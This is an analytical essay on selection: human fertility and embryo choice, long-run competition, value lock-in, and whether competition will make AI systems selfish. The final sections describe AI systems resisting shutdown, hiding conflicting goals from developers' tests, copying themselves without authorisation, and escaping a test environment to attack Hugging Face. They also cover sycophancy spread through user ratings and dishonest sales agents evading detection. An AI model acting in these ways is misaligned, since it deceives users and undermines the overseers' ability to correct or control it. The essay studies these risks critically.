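Aitken notes that more than 5% of newborns in Denmark and Australia are now conceived through assisted reproduction. But there is no evidence yet that human fecundity has changed for genetic reasons. No country has a validated system for tracking fecundity, and the number of people who seek treatment is a poor measure of it because that number depends on public funding, regulation and the age at which couples start trying.

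Aitken also goes too far in claiming that modern society has obliterated selection for high fertility. The genome search described earlier suggests that physical differences still affect who has children. Aitken reports that success rates for assisted reproduction fall with a woman's age, as natural fertility does. As women postpone having children, selection may favour those who can still conceive at 40. Treatment could therefore weaken selection against some causes of infertility while later births strengthen it against others.

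### Sex selection in South Korea

Many parents have already chosen the sex of their children. Without intervention, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. South Korea's official birth statistics show about 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990, when many couples used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters. By the early 2020s the ratio was back to about 105.

Selection on birth rates cannot explain such a change in little more than a generation. The most likely cause is that parents came to care less about having a son, as daughters gained education and income and families relied less on sons for support in old age. South Korea banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987, three years before the peak, so the ban alone did not end sex selection. Stricter enforcement later may have helped.

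South Korea's sex ratio at birth could recover completely because choosing a son does not make that son more likely to father boys. Without a continuing preference for sons, each generation returns to about 105 boys per 100 girls. Selection for height or IQ would leave some genetic change behind even if parents lost interest. But in both cases, the direction of future change depends on what the next parents want. South Korean parents changed their minds within thirty years, so extrapolating from 1990 would have wrongly predicted a growing surplus of men.

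### Whether parents will choose happier and kinder children

The philosopher David Pearce has argued that parental choice will eventually remove suffering from human life. In a talk published as BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), he predicts that within a thousand years people's worst moments will be better than today's best. He reasons that as genetic technology becomes cheap, few parents will knowingly choose a gene variant that makes a child more anxious or depressed. Most will prefer a cheerful temperament, partly because happy children are easier to raise and more likely to succeed. Billions of separate decisions could then raise average happiness without any government plan. Pearce does not claim that happy people will have more children.

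Pearce informally asked people how happy a temperament they would choose for a child on a scale of 1 to 10. He estimates that most would pick 8 or 9, though a surprising number said 10. He expects the average to keep rising because each generation will treat the previous generation's enhancement as the normal minimum. Whether it does depends on how people understand the scale, which an informal poll cannot establish. If 8 means "happier than most people are now", parents will keep choosing higher levels as the average rises. If it means a fixed level of happiness, the average will rise to about 8 and stop.

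The genetic evidence is also weaker than Pearce thought. His main example is a variant of the serotonin transporter gene that supposedly raised the chance of depression from 30% to 80% in people who had suffered several misfortunes. Much larger later studies have not confirmed this. Parents who had chosen embryos by that variant would have gained little or nothing, and would not have found out for decades. Polygenic scores are better supported, but choosing embryos by them produces only small gains in behavioural traits, far short of the change Pearce predicts.

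Status competition could push parents towards other traits. Pearce accepts that many parents are ambitious, and gives height as an example of an advantage that disappears when everyone has it. If all parents choose taller children, nobody gains in rank, and people may suffer the health problems of greater height. Parents might still do it, because a couple who refused would have a relatively short child. Pearce replies that happiness benefits a child however happy other people are. That is true, but parents choosing among five embryos must often give up some of one trait to get more of another. If they care most about admission to a good university, they may accept a gloomier child with a higher score for education.

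Pearce's argument is less convincing for kindness than for happiness, because much of the benefit of kindness goes to other people. Pearce suggests that parents could make their children more trusting and generous, with immense benefits for society. But a parent may want everyone else's children to be generous and still worry that a very trusting child will lose out to less scrupulous classmates. Each couple could then choose a tougher child even if all of them would prefer a kinder society. Parents do have some reason of their own to choose kindness, since kind children tend to have better friendships and treat their parents well.

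Parents will also disagree about which traits are good. Pearce expects religious parents to choose a spiritual temperament and secular parents a more worldly one. He thinks parents will rarely select for a disability, but notes that some deaf parents have chosen deafness. If 60% of the parents who select for a trait want more of it and 40% want less, the population changes a fifth as much as if they all agreed. Disagreement should matter less for severe depression, which almost nobody wants for a child, than for religiosity, ambition or obedience.

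Even parents who agree with each other may want several traits at once. According to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight, most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. This is plausible, though Herasight has an interest in saying so. If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. The gain of 0.26 standard deviations would fall to 0.13, before accounting for embryos that fail.

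Traits are also often correlated, so selecting for one changes others. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* explains that the same genes may affect both traits, or one trait may cause the other. Selecting for education, for example, could lower birth rates, because the genetic correlation between education and number of children is −0.35, as described earlier. If the two traits were equally heritable, choosing an embryo with an expected gain of 0.26 standard deviations in education would reduce the number of children that the resulting person is expected to have by about 0.09 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a child. The chosen genes would then spread less in later generations, unless parents in those generations chose them again.

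Pearce worries about similar side effects. He asks whether removing genes for bipolar disorder would also remove some artistic talent, and whether removing genes for autism would mean fewer scientists like Newton and Einstein. Diagnoses of people who died long ago are weak evidence, but the general concern is reasonable. A variant that makes people less anxious might also make them less careful, and parents would learn this only after many children had grown up with it.

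Genes may even have opposite effects in successive generations. The blog post on embryo selection describes a study of cognitive ability that found a correlation of −0.59 between the effects of genetic variants in children and the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. If this result is correct, a variant that raises a child's ability might lower the ability of that child's own children through the way they are raised. The post suggests that unrecognised biases in the data are a more likely explanation. Either way, a gain predicted for one generation may not last into the next.

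Finally, most people may continue to conceive without any testing. Pearce calls this a powerful objection and answers it with a second prediction, that medicine will end ageing. He expects that if people stop dying of old age, the Earth will fill up, births will have to become rare and tightly controlled, and the few people born will be carefully planned. But a government that controlled births might decide who could have children and which traits to allow, and it could prefer obedience to happiness. Pearce also concedes that if most people agreed to postpone having children, an inherited tendency to break the rules would spread, at least for a time. His forecast of happier children would then depend both on what parents wanted and on how well the state enforced its limits.

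## When agents foresee selection and act on it

The general argument for a takeover assumes that no one foresees selection and acts to change it. This is fair for the past, since no animal and hardly any human parent has planned around natural selection. It is much less safe for the next thousands or millions of years, because agents who understand selection could have children to spread their values, agree to limit reproduction, or build institutions that keep their values from changing.

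### Family size over thousands of years

Robin Hanson makes the long-run version of the argument in a blog post, *Future Fertility*. He notes that some young women who feel sure they will never want children badly want them ten years later, and he thinks humanity should be similarly cautious about predicting its future wishes from its present ones. People in rich countries could raise far more children than they do, and groups that have more are slowly growing as a share of the population. His examples are the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons. The Mormons now look like a poor example because many leave the church they grew up in, but Hanson does not claim to know which groups will last.

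He concludes that a substantial fraction of the population will eventually have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least once a century. With generations of 30 years, doubling in a century takes about 2.6 children per woman, only half a child above replacement. The Amish population doubles five times as fast, about once every 20 years.

Hanson argues that the economy cannot keep doubling every century forever, and that once the population grows faster than the economy, average income must fall until people cannot afford more children. If the population doubled every 100 years and the economy every 200, average income would halve every 200 years. An average income that started at fifty times subsistence would fall to subsistence after about 1,100 years.

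Hanson says this holds only if society stays competitive, without strong central coordination, and enough people are free to choose how many children to have at close to the real cost of raising them. Families must also continue to differ in heritable ways, though the inheritance could be cultural, or stored in computer files instead of DNA. He allows that some countries may restrict births for a time.

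As evidence, he points out that humans lived near subsistence until about 1800, which he attributes to selection for behaviour that kept populations as large as they could be. But before reliable contraception, populations could grow that large without anyone wanting a large family. The long timescale supports his view better, because over thousands of years only one group with high fertility and high retention has to last. But everyone else would also have time to respond, and they would probably notice a thousand years of falling incomes.

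### How competition could remove what people value

Unrestrained competition might bring outcomes worse than poverty. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and productive while everything that makes it worth living disappears.

In one future, people copy their minds onto computers as "uploads". These uploads can buy services from specialised modules that do their accounts, write their letters and eventually make their personal decisions. More efficient uploads gradually displace those that still do these things themselves. The process could end in an economy of very capable modules with no conscious being left to enjoy the wealth. In the other future, the workers remain conscious, but those who spend time on friendship, music or games lose out to those who do nothing but dull work.

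Uploads would also make selection much faster. A copy needs no childhood, and Bostrom suggests that an upload population could double in days. A population that started with one upload and doubled every week would exceed 8 billion after 33 weeks. No welfare system could guarantee them all an income, so the fall to subsistence that Hanson describes could take less than a year.

Bostrom wants to weaken the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has so far, but he does not predict either future. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Everyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the other planets and look back on a long record of success. That record is therefore weak evidence about the odds of success.

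A reader commented under one of Hanson's later posts that natural selection also gave us the instincts we like. Love and play helped our ancestors to reproduce, and art and humour may have spread because they are hard-to-fake signs of a capable mind. Bostrom doubts that such displays would survive among uploads. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as a lender reads a borrower's bank statements instead of judging their wealth by their watch.

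How likely these futures are depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Bostrom concedes that modules may work well together only when each is tailored to the others, in which case the most efficient unit might resemble a human mind. Selection for good workers also need not make them miserable. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi 2025) notes that such selection might give digital minds more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly.

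Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and leisure "eudaemonic", and they could lose in two ways. They could run out of resources and die out, or their numbers could hold steady while their share of the total shrinks. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that people who are content with their present values must accept a declining share. Bostrom thinks even a declining share would be a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported many more good lives. That judgement depends on how much it matters if possible people never exist. Share alone is also a poor measure, since a tenth of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would be ten times the size of today's entire economy.

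### Expanding first and spending later

Both authors assume that agents with goals other than reproduction will reproduce less. An agent that understands selection could instead reproduce as fast as its rivals and pursue its real goal later. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman, who published it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013.

Shulman imagined two civilisations that spread through space with self-copying probes. One wants to fill the universe with happy people, while the other wants only to expand. The first can also expand at full speed, and fill its territory with happy people once the frontier has moved on. Its probes need only some extra instructions, which add very little to the data any such probe must carry. Even if the extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light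 years, which would matter less than luck.

A simple example shows how much a group can gain by delaying spending on its real goal. Two groups start with equal resources, which double every round. The first never spends anything. The second spends 5% of its stock on its goal after each doubling, so after 50 rounds it has 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the first group's resources. If the second group instead waits until the fiftieth round, it falls behind only by what it spends then.

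| What the group does | Resources after 50 rounds, relative to the rival | Total spent on its goal, relative to the rival's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 5% in every round | 8% | 0.9% |
| Waits, then spends 5% once | 95% | 5% |
| Waits, then spends half | 50% | 50% |

By waiting and spending 5% once, the group achieves nearly six times as much as it would by spending 5% in all fifty rounds, and it keeps almost all of its resources.

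Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, concludes that selection favours patience. Whether someone wants a universe full of happy people or one full of copies of himself, he has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them. Patient investors also end up richer than impatient ones, whatever they plan to buy. Christiano expects preferences about one's own life to die out and preferences about the distant future to prevail. This is plausible for mortal people, who have to enjoy their resources before they die, but a selfish person who expected to live for a million years could be as patient as any altruist.

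Christiano gives two reasons why nothing like this has happened in the history of life. Animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so they evolved direct drives to eat, mate and protect their young. Humans can plan, but their children do not reliably share their values. If each child of a supporter has a 60% chance of keeping the founder's cause, and nobody else adopts it, only 0.6% of the founder's descendants will still hold it after ten generations. Organisations have a similar problem because they must hire from a population that does not share the founder's aims. Having children for a cause is therefore a weak strategy for a human family, though it would be much stronger for agents that can copy themselves exactly.

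The strategy also requires that spending eventually become safe. If there were always more territory to win, even a tiny delay would eventually leave the slower civilisation surrounded, so it would never be safe to stop expanding. Shulman answers that the race has an end because the universe's expansion puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. In tens of billions of years, the same expansion will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another, after which nobody could attack from outside. Assadi compares this to the Andaman Islanders, who could go on living as hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

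### What can go wrong while waiting

A group that waits may no longer want the same things by the time it acts. Suppose that in each round, 1% of the resources still devoted to its goal pass to members who have lost interest in it. About 60% would remain devoted to the goal after 50 rounds, but only 0.7% after 500. Drift of 5% per round would reduce these resources as fast as spending 5% per round, without achieving anything.

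Selection can also push the drift in one direction. Members who care most about happy lives will find it hardest to postpone them. If they give in and spend 1% per round, they fall behind members who have stopped caring, at the same rate as in the previous example. After enough rounds, the group would consist mostly of agents that value expansion for its own sake. Patience therefore protects a goal only if agents can hold the goal firmly without acting on it. Such self-control might be easier to build into a machine than to find in people, but designers would need to get it right before sending out the first probe.

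Rivals are a further danger. A group that starts spending its savings has less left for defence against rivals that may put everything into weapons. If attacking is easier than defending, the patient group must keep arming itself or lose what it has saved.

Even if patience succeeds, the results may be bad, because people with terrible goals can be patient too. The paper *Should we expect the future to be good* makes this objection to Christiano with a model of three groups. People who care about the distant future and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group rises to just over 20% of the population, then declines as the fanatics take over.

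The rates are invented, and the paper acknowledges that neither group will probably keep a constant lead. It argues more persuasively that caring about the future can make people less effective at shaping it. Someone who worries about consequences a thousand years away may hesitate to do anything drastic, while a politician who wants only to win the next election may change institutions for centuries. Christiano's argument applies to people who gather and keep resources, but many people who care about the future do neither.

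### Changing what selection rewards

Agents who do not trust themselves to wait could try to change which traits succeed. Bostrom thinks the simplest plan, preventing harmful variants from arising, would fail. Software can check each copy for errors, but new characters would still arise as minds learn, improve themselves and exchange modules. Some people alive today would also gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could. To prevent all this, a society would have to forbid almost every kind of change.

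He prefers to alter the rewards with taxes and subsidies. Suppose that agents who outsource everything multiply their resources by 2.2 per round, while eudaemonic agents double theirs. If the two groups start with equal resources, a tax of about 4.5% on the outsourcers' resources at the end of the round, paid to the eudaemonic agents, leaves both groups with 2.1 times what they started with. The outsourcers can then keep doing the work they do best without crowding out the eudaemonic agents.

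Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could pay for their own survival without a government. Richer rivals could rob them, or lobby for laws that have the same effect. Some of their descendants will adopt other values, so the type will shrink unless as many outsiders convert to theirs. And a million people may all want such beings to exist in the far future while each leaves the expense to the rest. Hardin saw the same difficulty in voluntary limits on births.

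A single country cannot solve the problem by taxing its own outsourcers. If its economy grew by a factor of 2.1 per round and a rival made up entirely of outsourcers grew by 2.2, the country would fall to about 10% of the rival's size after 50 rounds. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI system, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that could enforce itself.

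Foresight can make matters worse where no such power exists. Bostrom points out that countries which expect to lose may abandon their policies in advance, so the effects of selection arrive before selection itself. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* recommends such a strategy, proposing that humanity work out which characteristics selection will favour and adopt them to survive. This advice is attractive if those characteristics include cooperation on a larger scale, but if they include giving up leisure or consciousness, following it would deliberately bring about the bad futures Bostrom describes.

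Assadi considers whether coordination could work without a world government. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the spread of farming as a past example. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers usually won when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had no way to agree across continents to keep farming out.

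Smaller groups have managed to restrain themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day and watched for cheating themselves, without an outside authority. Countries are harder to monitor. Assadi suggests that they could deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But a 2015 programming contest showed how one side might corrupt such a machine. Contestants wrote software that only appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

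To estimate the overall risk, Assadi considers three protections: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and defences strong enough that a society can ignore its competitors. If competition is bound to shape the future when all three are missing, then

**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)**

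Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 60% and 50% gives 15%. This estimate assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, so a high risk of extinction would reduce it. Assadi is right that dismissing the danger requires great confidence that at least one protection will exist, but three moderately likely protections together can justify that confidence. If each has a 78% chance of existing when the earlier ones fail, the risk is about 1%.

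Protection from selection also has to last, and Assadi notes that a world government could rule for a million years and still cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will support life. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, is unsure whether competition or a unified government will decide the future, and adds that ending competition would probably not end suffering. A unified government able to stop selection from removing good values could just as easily protect cruel ones.

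### Fixing values in place

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make values last far longer than any government has. By AGI they mean AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. They claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

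Human societies' values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system need not die, and if its goals drift, its operators can restore an earlier version. Keeping several copies makes accidental changes extremely rare. Suppose a system stores five copies of each piece of data and regularly corrects any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a one in a million chance of being corrupted between checks, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupted between the same two checks is about one in 10¹⁷. Copies on different continents would also survive local disasters, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate interference would be likely to stop the system from preserving its data.

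Accurate copying solves only part of the problem, because a perfectly preserved civilisation can still lose to one that expands faster. Fixed values escape selection only where their holders are dominant, well defended or able to compete while they wait. This is why lock-in fits well with the other two strategies. It would prevent values from drifting during a long wait, and it could keep a singleton from gradually changing its purpose. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson doubts that people can maintain such protection for long and warns that the arrangement might itself drift towards other values. Exact copying and repair partly answer his objection, but they cannot prevent a later ruler from deciding to change the system.

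Stored values also have to apply to situations the people who wrote them never imagined. An instruction to protect human life does not settle whether an uploaded mind is human, and an AI system that reasons about the question may reach a conclusion its designers would have rejected. Preventing this completely would mean halting progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology, because new inventions keep raising such questions.

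The more serious danger is that the first people able to lock in their values will lock in bad ones. If the citizens of ancient Athens could have done so, they would probably have made slavery permanent. Reformers today rely on rulers dying and children disagreeing with their parents, and a successful lock-in would remove both sources of change.

A less rigid system could preserve only a few rules, such as a ban on conquest and a procedure for amending everything else. Bostrom similarly says that a singleton could allow experiments and intervene later if one turned out badly. But the experiment may also change the values of the people or machines who decide whether to intervene, and they may then see nothing wrong with the result.

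## Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

Developers can copy an AI system exactly, sell it to thousands of customers and replace it within months. If selection shapes AI systems as it shaped animals, the systems that spread could have traits that nobody wanted, such as a tendency to resist shutdown. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is likely. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems evolve more like pets and livestock than like wild animals, because people decide which ones to copy.

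### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system or its kind spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. An AI system is also selfish in this sense if it does a job so cheaply that its owner dismisses the people who used to do it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. These definitions are so broad that a system could be selfish and still do everything its owner asks.

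The argument has six premises.

1. **Variation.** Many AI systems will exist, with different goals, abilities and restrictions.
2. **Retention.** Later systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some designs will spread more than others.
4. **Competition.** Rivalry between firms and between countries, more than anyone's wish for safety, will decide which designs spread.
5. **Selfish advantage.** Deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power will help a design to spread.
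6. **No natural brake.** The forces that make animals and people cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with people.

*Conclusion:* the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, and AI development easily meets them. Firms adapt models to different customers, reuse code and data from old models in new ones, and drop products that sell badly. Web browsers also meet the conditions, yet they have not become a threat to humanity. Hendrycks describes how Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, but he thinks AI agents are more dangerous than browsers because they can act on their own. The argument therefore depends on the other three premises.

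The case for the fourth premise is that delegating work to AI systems saves money. A firm checks its system's work at first, then stops after months without a mistake. Later it gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire people, and its rivals must do the same or lose business. Some firms will also relax the rules, for example by telling a system not to get caught breaking the law rather than not to break it. A system with looser rules has more options, so it will usually do better.

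Hendrycks finds evidence in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, which produces more capable systems that even their makers do not fully understand. This history shows that competition can lead developers to give up transparency, but not that it favours disobedience, since a program can be obedient even if nobody understands how it works.

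The fifth premise is easiest to see with two AI systems that do the same work. The owner can switch one off at any time, but the other runs so much of the business that switching it off would halt it. After a few years, the second is more likely to still be running, even if neither wants to survive. Systems that learn from human ratings may also learn to say what people expect to hear, even when it is false.

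For the sixth premise, Hendrycks goes through the main explanations of cooperation in nature. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems have far more in common with one another than with people. Animals and people also help those who can repay them, but very capable AI systems might gain as little from people as people gain from ravens. Groups that cooperate can defeat groups that don't, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. Moral reasoning would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, acting on them is good for humans, and AI systems choose to act on them.

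These points explain why unguided evolution would probably not produce kindness towards people. They are weaker when people do the selecting. Many spaniels are affectionate towards their owners, despite not being closely related to them, because breeders preferred affectionate dogs.

Hendrycks also argues that AI systems could evolve quickly, with many generations passing within minutes and millions or billions within a human lifetime. That might be true of systems that copy and modify themselves. But a firm that releases a new model every six months produces only 20 generations in a decade, and its engineers can test each one.

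### Why breeding differs from blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. In their view, Hendrycks shows that selection happens in this minimal sense, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. In an appendix, Hendrycks justifies ignoring this difference by arguing that people who choose under competitive pressure often have little choice, so a firm that must adopt the most profitable system or go bankrupt is not free to prefer a gentle one. This is a good point about the firm's freedom, but which system is most profitable still depends on what customers will pay for and what the law allows.

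To show how much the difference matters, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", which has one dimension for each feature that affects how selection works. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is how smoothly fitness changes with design, since selection works best when small changes in design make small differences to success. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck.

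Wild mammals are a clear case of Darwinian evolution by these standards. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but the copies don't vary. AI systems differ from wild animals in several ways.

| Feature | Wild animals | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely changes that engineers choose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs |
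| Lines of descent | Mostly separate branches | Tangled, because firms borrow from one another |
| Who decides what reproduces | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection is weaker when traits can pass between separate lineages, which is called horizontal transmission. If one firm's model writes better code, other firms can adopt the technique, and their models survive. But harmful traits can spread this way too. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and a firm can copy a competitor's method for keeping users online. Horizontal transmission makes it harder to predict which system will win, but does little to stop a profitable trait from becoming common.

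Foresight is a better reason to expect AI to evolve differently. Engineers who understand aerodynamics can design a wing without testing random shapes, and AI engineers can likewise predict some of the effects of a change. Even when they can't, they can choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice more important than control over variation. A dog breeder, for example, has to wait for random mutations but can still produce docile dogs by choosing which ones reproduce.

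Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders killed many aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so dogs in many breeds became meek and obedient even though they were competing to reproduce. People have so far had similar control over AI systems. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers also try to remove systems that deceive or disobey, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

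Something domesticated can still be dangerous, however. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Breeding can also go wrong in ways breeders don't foresee. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

An AI system that understood how developers choose between systems could hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to have produced it, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

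Selfishness could also begin as an accident of training, and selection could then favour the systems that conceal it. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate systems, ten of which have goals that conflict with their users' goals. Eight of the ten reveal this, and the developer discards them. The share of systems with conflicting goals falls from 1% to 0.2%, but the two that remain are harder to detect because they hid their goals.

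Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between firms need not reward dangerous products. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers wanted safe flights and governments set standards. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's poor security, the airline paid settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer and now causes few deaths per unit of energy.

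They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well. Its harms can also be harder to notice. The whole world hears about it when an unsafe plane crashes with passengers on board, but a firm may profit from an AI system that misleads its customers without the customers ever finding out.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems "go feral", as domesticated animals do when they escape and breed without human control. The two philosophers add that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would be little comfort to people, because the systems would be planning for their own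 purposes. Planning wouldn't end competition either, since Bostrom's eudaemonic agents understand selection and can still lose to more efficient rivals.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises undirected in an open environment.

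This distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral systems, but the three researchers are much more worried that AI will cross from one to the other. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, AI systems could evolve faster than organisms because they can pass on improvements acquired during use. The researchers' main recommendation, according to the statement, is that humans should keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

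Boudry responded in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, and in July with a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He makes his fullest case in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes the April paper's objections to the domestication analogy and answers each of them.

One objection is that farmers select animals and plants for traits such as tastier milk, which do not help them escape, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a system that writes software and uses the internet has skills that would help it evade control. Boudry is right that ability does not create a wish to escape. If the wish arose for another reason, though,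 it would matter more in a more capable system.

The April paper also objects that no single breeder is in charge when anyone can download a model, modify it and pass it on. Boudry replies that medieval dogs and crops had thousands of breeders too. He argues that because breeders want different things, one selfish type is less likely to spread everywhere. But having many breeders also makes it more likely that at least one will do something reckless. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a system that copies itself without supervision, the probability that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 63%.

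The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. The April paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem because the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so they still decide what counts as success. People would lose much of that control if agents could earn money and spend it on making copies of themselves.

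Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true, but notes that dog breeders also relied on outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

Dog breeders could tolerate missing rare failures, because one vicious dog can do only limited harm. An AI system that fails dangerously three times in 10,000 uses would still have a 5% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. At a million uses a day, it would fail about 300 times a day. Even these figures assume that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

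Müller and colleagues also cite reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in some cases without authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this copying, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on, and survive long enough for the more successful ones to multiply.

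In a recent incident, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can escape human control without having evolved a drive to do so. A reader of Boudry's post cited it as proof that the line between domesticated and feral systems had collapsed. But it is not by itself evidence of Darwinian selection, which would require agents that escape to leave more copies than agents that don't.

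### What users and firms select for

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would form emotional bonds with charming AI systems and be outraged by proposals to destroy them. GPT-4o's charm delayed its retirement by about six months, which did not require the model to have a desire to survive. But OpenAI made every decision about the model's future, including the one to retire it, so the case also fits the domestication account. The protest may have a longer effect on other models. If developers make later models warmer to keep the users who protested, warmth will persist after GPT-4o's retirement.

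Users may also reward flattery. Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers all favour obedient and helpful systems, even to the point of making them annoyingly sycophantic. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim, in *What Does AI Want?*, that whether a model is copied in future does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. If users give better ratings to a model that tells them what they want to hear, and the developer uses those ratings to train the next model, misleading users helps flattery to spread, even if nobody intends it.

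Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that developers select parameters, designs and training methods, not whole systems struggling to survive. Many products now combine dozens of models that run only as long as a task requires, so there may be no lasting individual whose survival is at stake. This is a good reason to doubt that such products have an instinct for self-preservation, but a weaker reason to doubt that selection can spread a habit of flattery, because a trait can pass from one product to the next even if no product lasts.

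Firms that buy AI systems have different priorities from people who chat with them. Any disobedience will hurt a company that uses an AI system for its accounts, so the company has good reason to choose an obedient system. The company may care less if the system misleads other people on its behalf.

Others may undo a developer's choices after release. The April paper warns that platforms may favour systems that hold people's attention or evade filters, while hostile users favour systems that are good at attacking others. Boudry replies that these systems would still serve human aims, as cigarettes serve those of tobacco companies, so calling them selfish is misleading. He may be right about the word, but cigarettes are just as harmful to smokers whether a company or blind evolution made them addictive.

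Whether dishonest systems spread depends partly on how often people catch them. Suppose firms start with equal numbers of two versions of a sales agent. One is always honest, while the other misleads customers when it is unlikely to be caught and earns 5% more as a result. In each round, firms expand the use of each version in proportion to its earnings, then remove any dishonest agents they have caught.

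| Dishonest agents removed per round | Dishonest agents per honest agent after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5 |
| 2% | 4.2 |
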